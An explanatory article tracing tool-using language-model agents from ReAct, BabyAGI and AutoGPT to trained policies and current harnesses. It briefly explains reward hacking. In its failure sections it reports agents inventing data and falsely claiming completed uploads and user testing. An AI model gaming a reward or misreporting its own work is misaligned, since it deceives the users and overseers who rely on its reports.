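# Tool-using language-model agents from AutoGPT and BabyAGI to policies trained by reinforcement learning

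## What a tool-using language-model agent is

A tool-using agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model chooses an action, such as searching the web or writing a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses another action or stops. People use these agents to write and repair code, research questions on the web, and do office work. The first to become widely popular, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, appeared in spring 2023 and used prompts to direct a general-purpose model. AI companies have since trained their models to choose actions in this loop.

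### From text to action

A language model continues a text called the prompt. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words under its current scheme for cutting text, so a token averages a little over half a word.

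The model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, a limit called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on. Everything in a request counts toward the limit, including the instructions, tool descriptions, and all earlier messages and tool results, as does the reply the model is writing. Anthropic's newer models have windows of a million tokens, and its older ones have 200,000. Accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, even when everything fits in the window.

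The model's text has no effect until the harness, the ordinary software around the model, acts on it. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To act, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The harness parses the call, runs the matching operation and adds the output, called the observation, to the prompt for the next round. An observation may be a web page, an error message or a test result.

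*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a real example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex gives the model a tool named `shell`, whose arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit. When a user asks for a diagram to be added to a project's documentation, the model produces a call to `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command on the user's machine and appends the file's contents to the prompt.

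Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs, and the model decides when to call them. The model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. A call has no effect until a program runs it, so that program is also the place to put restrictions. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine with limited access to files and the network. According to Bolin, the sandbox does not cover tools that users add from elsewhere, which must enforce their own limits.

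### One small task

Suppose a user asks an agent to find AutoGPT's first release date and save it in a file named `release.txt`. The harness provides tools to search, open web pages, write files, and run shell commands. The first prompt contains the tool descriptions and the user's request.

The model's first output is a call to the search tool with the query "AutoGPT first release date". The harness passes the query to a search engine, which returns ten results, each with a title, a URL and a line of text. The harness then adds these results to the prompt as the observation.

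With that list in the prompt, the model calls the page tool on the third result, an encyclopedia article. The harness fetches the page and adds several thousand tokens of text to the prompt, including the sentence that gives the date as March 30, 2023.

The third action is a call to the file tool, with `release.txt` as the name and the date as the content. The harness creates the file and returns a one-line confirmation. In the next round, the model produces only a message telling the user that the file is ready. Because there is no tool call, the harness ends the loop. The trajectory is the ordered record of all actions and observations in the attempt. The closing message is often its least important part because, as Bolin points out, a software agent's main output is usually the code it leaves on the machine.

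Even this short trajectory contains three decisions that recur in nearly all agent work. One is which tool to use, if any. The model could have produced the date from its training instead of calling a tool. Anthropic advises using tools for fresh or external data, such as current prices or the contents of a database, but not for general-knowledge questions. A release date from 2023 falls between these cases, because the model may well have learned it, but the user can't tell a remembered date from an invented one. Writing the file also involves a choice of tool, because the model could have used the shell instead.

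The agent also has to choose which link to follow. The ten results might include the project's own page, a news story about a later version and a copied blog post with a wrong date. A poor choice wastes a step, and the text of the bad page stays in the prompt and can end up in the file.

The agent must also decide when to stop. After reading the article, it could have opened a second page to check the date, and after writing the file, it could have read it back. Each check uses tokens and time, but skipping them leaves the user with an unconfirmed answer. The harness can also end the run, for example when the output reaches a length limit. The web-browsing model in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), built at OpenAI, already made all three decisions. Its commands included searching, following a numbered link, and ending browsing to answer.

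### The agent as a decision process

Researchers describe this loop with a standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for language models. At step t the world is in some state sₜ, which in the small task includes the whole web and every file on the machine. The agent never has access to all of it, and instead receives an observation oₜ = O(sₜ), such as ten lines of search results or the text of one page.

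The agent then takes an action aₜ, and the world moves to a new state with a certain probability:

sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Writing the file changes the state, while opening a page usually only gives the agent more information. Outcomes are probabilistic because the same action can have different results at different times. For example, a site may be down, or someone may have edited the article.

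The rule that gives the probability of each possible action is the policy, π. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write it as π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ is the full history up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The small task shows why the policy needs the history. When the agent is about to write the file, its latest observation is an encyclopedia article that does not contain the name `release.txt`. That name is in the user's request, at the start of the history. A policy given only the article could find the date but would not have the name of the file to write it to.

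In a language-model agent, the policy is the model and the context is the prompt, so the harness influences every decision by assembling the prompt. The prompt often contains less than the full history. Nakano and colleagues gave their model a new prompt at every step, with a written summary as its only memory of earlier steps. Codex sends the whole conversation each time until its length passes a threshold, then replaces it with a shorter version. If the shorter version omits a file name, the policy can no longer use that name.

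Yao and colleagues also added thoughts, which are reasoning written in ordinary language, to the agent's set of actions, alongside actions such as searching and clicking. A thought does not affect the outside world or return an observation, but it joins the context and so can influence later actions. For instance, before opening a link, the model might write that a news story about an update is unlikely to give the original release date.

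What remains is the reward, the number that training tries to raise. In the formulation of Zhang and colleagues the agent earns a reward when it completes the task, may earn smaller ones for progress along the way, and otherwise gets zero. Training adjusts the model's weights θ so as to maximise the expected total over a trajectory of T steps:

J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

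Here R is the reward for a step, E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the small task, a short program could open `release.txt` and return 1 if it contains the right date and 0 otherwise. A program or model that checks results like this is called a verifier.

The older way of training chat models is the special case T = 1, where the model gives one response to one prompt and that response is scored. Training over more steps is harder, mainly because a single score at the end has to be used to judge every step before it. If the file holds the wrong date, a score of 0 doesn't show whether the agent searched badly, opened the wrong page or copied the wrong line.

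### Learning from demonstrations and from attempts

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour. Software logs what people see on the screen and what they do as they carry out a task, and the model learns to predict their actions from the same observations. The first stage of training any language model works the same way, with human authors as the demonstrators. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates the method's weakness with an experiment from around 2009. Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to copy his own play in a racing game. Ross was a decent driver and kept to the middle of the track, so the recordings held few examples of getting back from the edge. When the network drifted a little, it had hardly any data for that situation, so it made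 a worse error and soon drove off the track. Ross and his adviser Drew Bagnell called this problem compounding errors. A web agent whose demonstrators always clicked the right link has much the same problem after its first wrong click.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on its own attempts. The model tries a task many times, a verifier or a human judge scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, and because the attempts include the model's own mistakes, training can also reinforce recoveries from them. Understanding AI reports a 2025 comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities in which models trained by imitation improved faster on familiar kinds of problem but got worse on unfamiliar ones, while models trained by RL did almost as well on unfamiliar problems as on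 familiar ones. Unlike imitation, RL requires the model to succeed some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. This is one reason developers usually begin with imitation. RL also requires someone to be able to score the result, which is easy for a game of Go and hard for a legal brief. If the scoring is careless, an agent can earn reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a verifier that checked only whether `release.txt` exists would reward an agent for creating an empty file.

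### A short timeline

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, divide the methods into prompting, supervised training on examples of tool use, and RL, and expect working systems to combine all three. The methods did not develop neatly in that order, since OpenAI had already tried RL on a browsing model in 2021.

- December 2021: Nakano and colleagues train GPT-3 to browse the web through text commands, using about 6,000 human demonstrations and then human judgements of its answers.
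- October 2022: Yao and colleagues get a frozen model, one whose weights they leave unchanged, to alternate thoughts and actions by putting a few worked examples in its prompt.
- Spring 2023: AutoGPT and BabyAGI run GPT-4 in a loop on open-ended goals. Most people have abandoned both by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI.
- 2023 to 2024: research teams fine-tune models on records of tool use. Hu and colleagues count among these efforts ToolLLM, which covered thousands of real software interfaces.
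- February 2025: OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presents an agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes researching a question on the web, after RL on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks.
- April 2025: OpenAI (2025) releases the models o3 and o4-mini, which it trained by RL in when to use tools as well as how.
- November 2026: every current model in Anthropic's *Models overview* can use tools, and the company recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for long agentic work. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes office tasks that take the agent days to complete.

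## Building the loop, from AutoGPT and BabyAGI to present harnesses

AutoGPT's loop descends from ReAct, a prompting method that Yao and colleagues published in October 2022. They kept their model, Google's PaLM-540B, frozen and put everything specific to the task in the prompt. For questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, they gave the model three actions. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of an article, `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence containing a given string, and `finish[answer]` ended the attempt. The prompt contained six examples that the researchers wrote themselves, each a full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. The model continued the pattern with a new question.

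Written thoughts helped only a little on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, where ReAct got 27.4% right, against 25.7% for the same prompts without thoughts. Reasoning without searching did slightly better than either, at 29.4%. On Fever, where the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning without searching. Existing systems trained for these benchmarks scored 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on Fever.

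The gains were larger on tasks with many steps. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a lamp. The best of six ReAct prompts completed 71% of the games, and the six averaged 57%. The best prompt without thoughts completed 45%, and an agent trained by imitation on 100,000 demonstrations for each type of chore completed 37%. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought a fully suitable item 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert shoppers.

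Yao and colleagues also read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts for each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model used reasoning alone, and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, in which the model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

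Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts themselves contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the results on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to interleaving reasoning with action. It also reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt performance. If this is right, AutoGPT was likely to perform poorly, because its users could type in any goal and its prompt specified a format but included no worked examples.

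### BabyAGI, call by call

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole company, according to Kahn (2023) in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Nakajima shared a first version of BabyAGI on Twitter on March 28, 2023, and a friend named it. The version that spread had 140 lines, 105 of them code, according to its README, *babyagi*. Nakajima described the idea to Fast Company Middle East as two ChatGPTs in conversation, one managing the tasks and the other doing them.

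In practice there were three prompts, all sent to a language model in a fixed order. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* gives them in full, in a version built with LangChain's open-source library for linking prompts together. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The harness takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model with the objective and the names of up to five earlier tasks. Whatever the model writes back counts as the result.
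2. The harness stores that result in a vector database. Such a database keeps each text with an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and so can find the stored texts closest to a query.
3. A second call gives the model the objective, the task just done, its result and the tasks still waiting. It asks for new tasks that do not overlap with the waiting ones.
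4. A third call asks the model to put the whole list in order, with the instruction "Do not remove any tasks."

Only the first of the three calls does any of the user's work. The fourth step also means that tasks leave the list one at a time. If n is the number waiting at the start of a cycle and g the number of new tasks from the second call, the next cycle starts with

n − 1 + g

tasks. The list gets shorter only when the model proposes nothing new, and a model that has just received a request for new tasks nearly always proposes some.

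The guide's example has the objective "Write a weather report for SF today" and starts with a single task, "Make a todo list", which was also BabyAGI's default first task.

| Cycle | Task | Result | Tasks waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a todo list | Four steps, from checking the temperature range to publishing the report | 5 |
| 2 | Gather data on the expected temperature range | A low of 55°F and a high of 68°F | 9 |
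| 3 | Check the current weather conditions | 65°F and clear, with a range of 60 to 70°F | Run ends at its limit of three cycles |

In the first cycle, the model answered with a four-step plan, which the task-creation call turned into five tasks. The third was to analyse the data and create the report. In the second cycle, the model took the first task and stated a temperature range. The task-creation call then added five more tasks, including calculating the average temperature, researching historical weather patterns, and comparing the forecast with the historical average. Writing the report, which had been third in a list of five, was now eighth in a list of nine.

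The model invented the temperatures. This version had no search tool or other connection to the outside world, so the execution call could only return text. LangChain describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". The third cycle's range also contradicts the second's, because the code stores every result but retrieves only the names of the tasks. When the model wrote 60 to 70, its prompt listed gathering the temperature range as a completed task but did not include the range.

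### AutoGPT, one command at a time

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company called Significant Gravitas in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023. Its loop was closer to the one agents use now. In each cycle, the model produced one command, and ordinary software carried it out.

An Auto-GPT run began with a name, a role and up to five goals. In *Decoding Auto-GPT*, Grootendorst follows a request for a vegan chocolate recipe, which GPT-4 first turned into an agent called RecipeGPT with its own description and goals. Every later prompt started with the agent's name, description and goals, followed by the constraints, the available commands, advice on self-assessment and the reply format. The prompt then included a summary of earlier events, which was only "I was created" in the first cycle, and a request to choose the next command.

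*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the prompt for an agent whose one goal was to write a short story about flowers. It lists twenty commands. Some are plainly useful, such as searching Google and writing a file. Others include sending a tweet, doing nothing, and starting another agent. The model had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, with a field for each of these:

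- a thought about the current situation
- the reasoning behind it
- a plan, as a short list
- criticism of its own approach
- a summary to say to the user
- the command, with its arguments

In the first cycle, the model planned seven steps, starting with research into the meanings of flowers and ending with tweeting the finished story to the user, which nobody had requested. In the criticism field, the model warned against plagiarism and clichés. Its command was a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings. The harness ran the search and saved the results and the model's reply to memory.

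The second prompt therefore contained a list of flower meanings, such as white roses for innocence and yellow ones for jealousy. The model then started a new agent named "Idea Generator" and told it to write a one-sentence summary of a story involving a flower, but the instructions left out the list from the search. The post's author, who was running the prompt by hand, had to add an extra argument to pass the list along. The author also saw little reason for the second agent, since it made no decision that the first model couldn't have made. A rewritten prompt without such agents needed about half as many model calls.

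LangChain's run of AutoGPT on the same San Francisco weather report shows its advantage over the plain BabyAGI loop. In the first reasoning field, the model wrote that the current weather was missing from its short-term memory and that it would need a search engine to find it. With a search command and a place to write down what was missing, the model searched for the weather instead of making up a number.

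For longer runs, AutoGPT stored each prompt and reply as an embedding in a vector database. The harness retrieved these records and had GPT-4 summarise them for the next prompt (Grootendorst). The database was hardly necessary, since Xiao worked out in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023) that a run would rarely reach 10,000 records. A computer can compare that many one by one in under a second, while each GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. Chen, who read the code on behalf of the venture capital firm Sequoia, thought that saving the history to an ordinary file worked just as well (*Exploring Autonomous Agents*).

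### What a run cost

GPT-4 with a context window of about 8,000 tokens cost $0.03 per thousand tokens of input and $0.06 per thousand of output. For N steps with x tokens of input and y of output each, the bill in dollars was

N × (0.03x + 0.06y) / 1,000

Xiao assumed that each step filled the context window, with 6,400 tokens in and 1,600 out. That comes to 28.8 cents a step, or $14.40 for the 50 steps Xiao thought typical of a small task. With shorter replies, say 7,500 tokens in and 500 out, 50 steps would use 375,000 input tokens and 25,000 output tokens, and cost $12.75. Input makes up 88% of that cost because the harness had to resend the instructions and history at every step.

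A window of this size also fills up fast. If every step adds 500 tokens of replies and results, sixteen steps fill it, even without counting the instructions, and the agent then has to drop some text. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* describes a bug that made this worse in AutoGPT by putting each of the model's replies into the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history.

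Xiao's larger complaint was that AutoGPT could not save a sequence of actions as a reusable function. A user who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay that again for a Thanksgiving one, instead of rerunning the same function with a different holiday.

### Why the loops went wrong

**Repeated subtasks.** Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 tutorials. It wrote the first one on its list, replaced the list, and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps before. The prompt for creating new tasks includes the tasks still waiting and the one just finished, but no earlier ones, so nothing in it discourages the model from proposing an old task again. In a ten-cycle run in LangChain's *BabyAGI*, this time with a search tool, the fifth and tenth tasks were both to research San Francisco's average wind speed over the past month. The answers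 were 3.2 and 2.7 metres per second.

AutoGPT also got stuck in loops. Xiao collected reports of runs that were still repeating themselves after a whole night, and blamed a narrow set of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a problem into parts. Poor memory can't be the only cause, because the ReAct agents of 2022 had the full history of the attempt in their prompts and still looped.

**Lost goals.** The objective of that ten-cycle run was to write a short weather report, but no task on any of its lists was to write one. The tasks were to find forecasts, research averages, draw graphs and compare the forecasts with the averages, worded so similarly that they are hard to tell apart. Some entries broke off in mid-sentence, presumably where the model's reply reached its length limit, and anything after them was lost. The run had met its objective at the start, when the model answered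 "Make a todo list" with two sentences about a sunny day with a temperature of 70 degrees and light winds. No step compared the results with the objective, so the loop continued for nine more cycles.

AutoGPT sometimes invented facts. Its best result for Tom's Hardware was a three-page website for a fictional web design firm, which took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The reviewer had specified that the firm collects no user data, but the site's privacy policy said that it might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. The home page described a team of experienced developers who did not exist. A human designer would have asked the client for details, but AutoGPT's prompt included the constraint "No user assistance". AutoGPT also invented a file. In a run that Chen examined, where the task was to plan a child's birthday party, the model tried to open `daughter_preferences.txt`,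 which had never existed.

**Errors fed back as input.** During the website task, AutoGPT wrote about uploading the pages to a server, although it had no command or password for doing so. One step later, it was reviewing its "successes" with the transfer. In another session, it proposed testing a tutorial on a group of users. About ten seconds after the reviewer gave permission, it reported that it had revised the text in response to the users' feedback. The harness saved the model's replies in the same memory as the output of real commands, so once a reply said that an upload had happened, the next prompt included that statement in the history and the model continued from there. Real error messages did not always help either. Chen describes agents that tried to open a tweet, received an error because they were not logged in, and could not work out how to proceed.

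These accounts describe single runs, mostly by people who had used the software for a few days, so they can't show how often each failure occurred. Researchers measured AutoGPT's performance on WebShop and ALFWorld later in 2023, in a study that belongs with the work on trained controllers. But the prompts and code alone show that several of the failures were built into the software and would have hindered a better model too.

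### What people made of them

AutoGPT gathered 44,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in seven days, by Xiao's count, and had more than 140,000 by the time Grootendorst wrote about it. Kahn reported that people were posting Twitter videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects, that others were using AutoGPT to research products, and that several had versions that wrote and debugged software. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought such agents could be much more powerful than language models alone and could easily imagine them becoming hard to control, but he considered accidentally running up a bill from OpenAI the most immediate danger. Nathan Benaich, an investor, said it would matter what the agents were suited for and how robust they would be once the public gave them every sort of task.

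Tom's Hardware found no practical use that either program did well, but expected both to improve as the underlying models did. Chen also wanted better models, but proposed changes to the harness too, including a better web browser, checks on command arguments, and fewer of the more powerful commands. Chen's view has mostly held up, since both the models and the harnesses had to change.

Both original programs have since been set aside. Nakajima moved the 2023 BabyAGI into an archive in September 2024, according to the later README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, and reused the name for a different framework. Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023 and turned to a new product, the AutoGPT Platform, where users set up workflows in advance. AutoGPT's README gives the example of a workflow that transcribes each new video, picks out quotable lines and publishes a post about them.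 The original program is now called AutoGPT Classic. Its README describes it as an experiment that has finished its initial research phase, and AutoGPT recommends it for educational purposes only.

### A harness in 2026

AutoGPT's *Introduction* sums up the original idea as "let an LLM decide what to do over and over", with the results going back into the prompt. That still describes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as well as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The differences are mostly in what goes into the prompt and what maintains the task list.

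In these harnesses, one model plans and acts in one continuous conversation. Claude Code keeps BabyAGI's central idea, the task list, as a tool that the model can use or ignore. When the model adds a task or ticks one off, it has the results of the earlier tasks in its context, whereas BabyAGI's task-creation call received only one result and a list of task names. The model can also decide that there is nothing left to add. And it can ask the user questions, which would have prevented the privacy policy for the fictional web design firm. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* reached the same conclusion in 2023, and the main addition in its rewritten prompt was an "ask" command.

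A single conversation eventually fills the context window, so Claude Code and Codex replace the older part with a summary near the limit, a step developers call compaction. AutoGPT also used summaries, but its window held only about 8,000 tokens, so it had to work from summaries and extracts almost from the start. A current Claude model with a window of a million tokens can keep an entire afternoon's work word for word before it needs compaction.

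The third change, notes in files, preserves details that a summary might omit. A developer can put standing instructions for a project in a text file, `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for Codex, and the harness adds the file's contents to the prompt at the start of every session. Compaction can't erase a goal written there, because the file is still on disk. OpenClaw keeps long-term memory in `MEMORY.md` and each day's notes in a separate file. Shortly before it compacts a conversation, it gives the model an extra turn to write down anything worth keeping.

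AutoGPT's prompt also told the model to save important information to files, but the model had to remember which files it had made and open them again. A fixed name and automatic loading remove that step. Another advantage of plain text over a vector database is that the user can open the file, see what the agent has recorded, and correct it. *The Death of the Vector Database* (Angela, 2026) describes the agents OpenClaw, Claude Code and Manus as converging on notes in Markdown, a simple text format, as their primary memory. The article comes from a company that sells memory software for agents, and its title overstates the change. OpenClaw can still build an index of embeddings to search its notes, though the record itself stays in the files.

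The fourth change is the use of sub-agents, which most resembles the agent designs of 2023. In Claude Code, the main agent can hand part of a job to another agent through a tool call. The sub-agent starts with an empty context and its own tools, works through its own loop, and returns a short report. AutoGPT's helpers mainly provided a second opinion from a weaker model, GPT-3.5, while today's sub-agents save space in the main agent's context. Suppose an agent needs one fact from somewhere in ten files of 8,000 tokens each. Reading them itself would add 80,000 tokens to its conversation, and the harness would include them in every later prompt until the next compaction. If a sub-agent reads the files and replies in 500 tokens, the main conversation grows by about 500 tokens instead.

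None of these changes stops a model from stating something false. At least in software work, it helps that many of the observations now come from programs whose output doesn't depend on what the model claims. If the model writes that it has fixed a bug and the next test run fails, the failure goes into the context along with the claim. Developers have also trained newer models to work in this kind of loop and to produce tool calls directly, instead of filling in a JSON form described in the prompt. Harnesses and models improved over the same years, so comparing AutoGPT with Claude Code doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

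### Several agents or one

In June 2025 two companies published opposite advice about multi-agent systems in the same week. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. One agent plans the research and uses tools to create other agents, which search at the same time. If a question is about the board members of many companies, for instance, the agents can split the companies between them. Anthropic tested a version in which Claude Opus 4 led and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 searched. The Decoder reports that this version outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests, which a language model judged.

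The multi-agent system also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent also uses far more tokens than a chat, so this figure doesn't show how many more the multi-agent system used than a single agent. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* links the improvement closely to the number of tokens used and to spreading the reasoning over several context windows. Part of the 90.2% gain may therefore come simply from letting an agent read more. A fair test of the multi-agent arrangement would let the single agent use the same number of tokens.

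Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems in a post titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan's example was a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. A lead agent assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, and the second produces a bird that neither looks nor moves like one from the game. Both followed their instructions reasonably, but the lead agent has to combine two pieces that don't fit. Yan argued that every action involves small, unstated decisions about style and structure, and that agents that can't see one another's work will make them differently. Passing the original request to both sub-agents doesn't solve this, because the decisions come up during the work. Yan recommended a single agent with one continuous history, plus a model to compress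 that history when a task runs long.

Yan's argument was mainly about building things and Anthropic's evidence was about looking things up, so the two conflict less than their titles suggest. Agents that read different web pages can't interfere with each other's work, and a lead agent can compare their findings if they disagree, but agents that write parts of the same program have to agree on a great deal. ByteByteGo likewise says that the multi-agent design suits research that divides into parallel strands and is less effective for tightly connected work such as coding. Cognition offers no comparable measurement, only an argument and its experience building coding agents. But the argument explains why a design that nearly doubled a research score did not simply take over software work.

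Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, had been sceptical of running several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt would usually do, but Anthropic's description changed his mind. He had already found a modest version of the idea in Claude Code, where the main agent passed some research on a codebase to a sub-agent and used the answer to continue its work. This arrangement largely avoids Yan's objection, since the sub-agent reads and reports while one agent makes the changes.

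Since then, developers have made more use of multiple agents, including for code. In February 2026 Anthropic added agent teams to Claude Code as an experimental feature. Several full sessions share a task list and can message one another, whereas a sub-agent could only report back to the agent that started it. OpenAI's Codex app, released the same month, lets agents work in parallel on separate copies of a project. This keeps them from overwriting one another's files, but not from making incompatible choices. The messages in Claude Code's agent teams are meant to help with that, but they use extra tokens. For a change that touches many connected parts of a program, a single agent with the whole history in its context remains the simpler choice. Some developers have also begun to train the delegating agent instead of instructing it by prompt.

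## Choosing a tool

Every agent must decide whether to call a tool, which one to call, what arguments to pass, and what to do if the call fails. In early 2023, developers relied mostly on the prompt to guide these decisions. They have since trained models to make tool calls, agreed on a common format for describing tools, and built software that prevents some kinds of mistakes.

### Whether to call a tool at all

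AutoGPT's prompt required a command in every cycle, so the model had little opportunity to decide that it didn't need one. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained a model, without human labels, to decide whether to call a tool. They considered a call worth making if its result made the text that followed easier to predict. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and its tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

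First, GPT-J inserted possible calls into ordinary web text, following a few examples in its prompt. Software ran these calls and discarded those that didn't help. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same text with the remaining calls left in.

The filter uses the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. For a call at position i in a text x, the loss is

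Lᵢ(z) = − Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j from i onwards

Here z is whatever the researchers put in front of the text. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that, so only calls that help at once can pass. The filter keeps a call if

min(Lᵢ(nothing), Lᵢ(call without result)) − Lᵢ(call with result) ≥ τ

The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools. The formula includes the middle term because a question can reveal part of the answer, and the filter should measure only the benefit of what the tool returned.

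In this example, a call to look up the length of the Nile comes just before the number in the sentence "The Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers, the White Nile being its main source". The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Next token | Weight | Probability without the call | Probability with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| , | 0.267 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
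| 853 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| kilometers | 0.133 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| , | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The loss is 2.16 without the call and 0.15 with the result. If the question alone lowers it to 2.10, the call scores 2.10 − 0.15 = 1.95 and passes. Most of the gain comes from the token "853", which the model was unlikely to guess. In the real data this call scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 by 23, in a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", scored −0.02 and failed. The filter also made mistakes. It rejected a calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt", which scored only 0.33, although the researchers judged it useful. A pointless search that returned an article about a pop song scored 0.92, just below the threshold.

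On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, the trained model got 40.4% right, against 14.8% with its tools switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. But Schick and colleagues overrode much of the model's trained judgement about when to call a tool. Without intervention, it called one on only 8.5% of the questions in one general-knowledge test. They therefore made it start a call whenever the token that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens, which raised the rate to 100% and accuracy from 19.3% to 26.3%. On a second test, the model had chosen fairly well without the rule, mostly skipping the tool on questions it could answer unaided, and the rule removed that selectivity. They also allowed only one call per input, to prevent endless calling, so the model could not use one tool's output in another. The filter also ignored how much computation a call required.

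In June 2023 OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a function, the programmer's term for a tool of this kind. The other big developers now train their models to do this too, and some have since used reinforcement learning that lowers the reward for each call. A person can also take part in the decision. The current specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

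### Which tool

Before function calling, one proposal gave the choice of tool to a separate component. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a design from AI21 Labs in which a small neural network, the router, sends each input to one of several expert modules. An expert could be a calculator, a currency converter, a company database or a smaller language model. If none of them fits, the input goes to a general-purpose language model. Developers can add an expert without changing the others, and only the router needs retraining. Karpas and colleagues deferred the question of how to route well, and others have since trained routers to choose among models and tools.

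Function calling removed the router, because the model itself reads all the tool descriptions and names the tool to use. The developer adds a schema to each description, formally listing the tool's arguments and their types. In one of OpenAI's examples, `get_current_weather` takes a location and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding a tool therefore requires no training, but the choice now depends heavily on the quality of the description.

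Developers still had to write a custom connector for every service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a common interface in November 2024. A company puts its tools behind a server, and any harness that follows the protocol can list the tools (`tools/list`) and run one (`tools/call`). Connecting five harnesses to twenty services would take 100 custom connectors, but only 25 implementations of the protocol, one for each harness and service. Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By July 2026 there were more than 10,000 active public servers, according to the trade publication Forkast.

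Connecting tools became so easy that agents began to have too many. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of an agent with five servers, including GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The servers supply 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything, over a quarter of a 200,000-token context window. Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000 of those tokens. Anthropic had seen descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

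A million-token context window makes space less of a problem, but models can still confuse similar tools. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Two servers may even both have a tool named `search`. The Model Context Protocol does not require harnesses to prevent this, but it recommends that they add a prefix for each server to the tool names.

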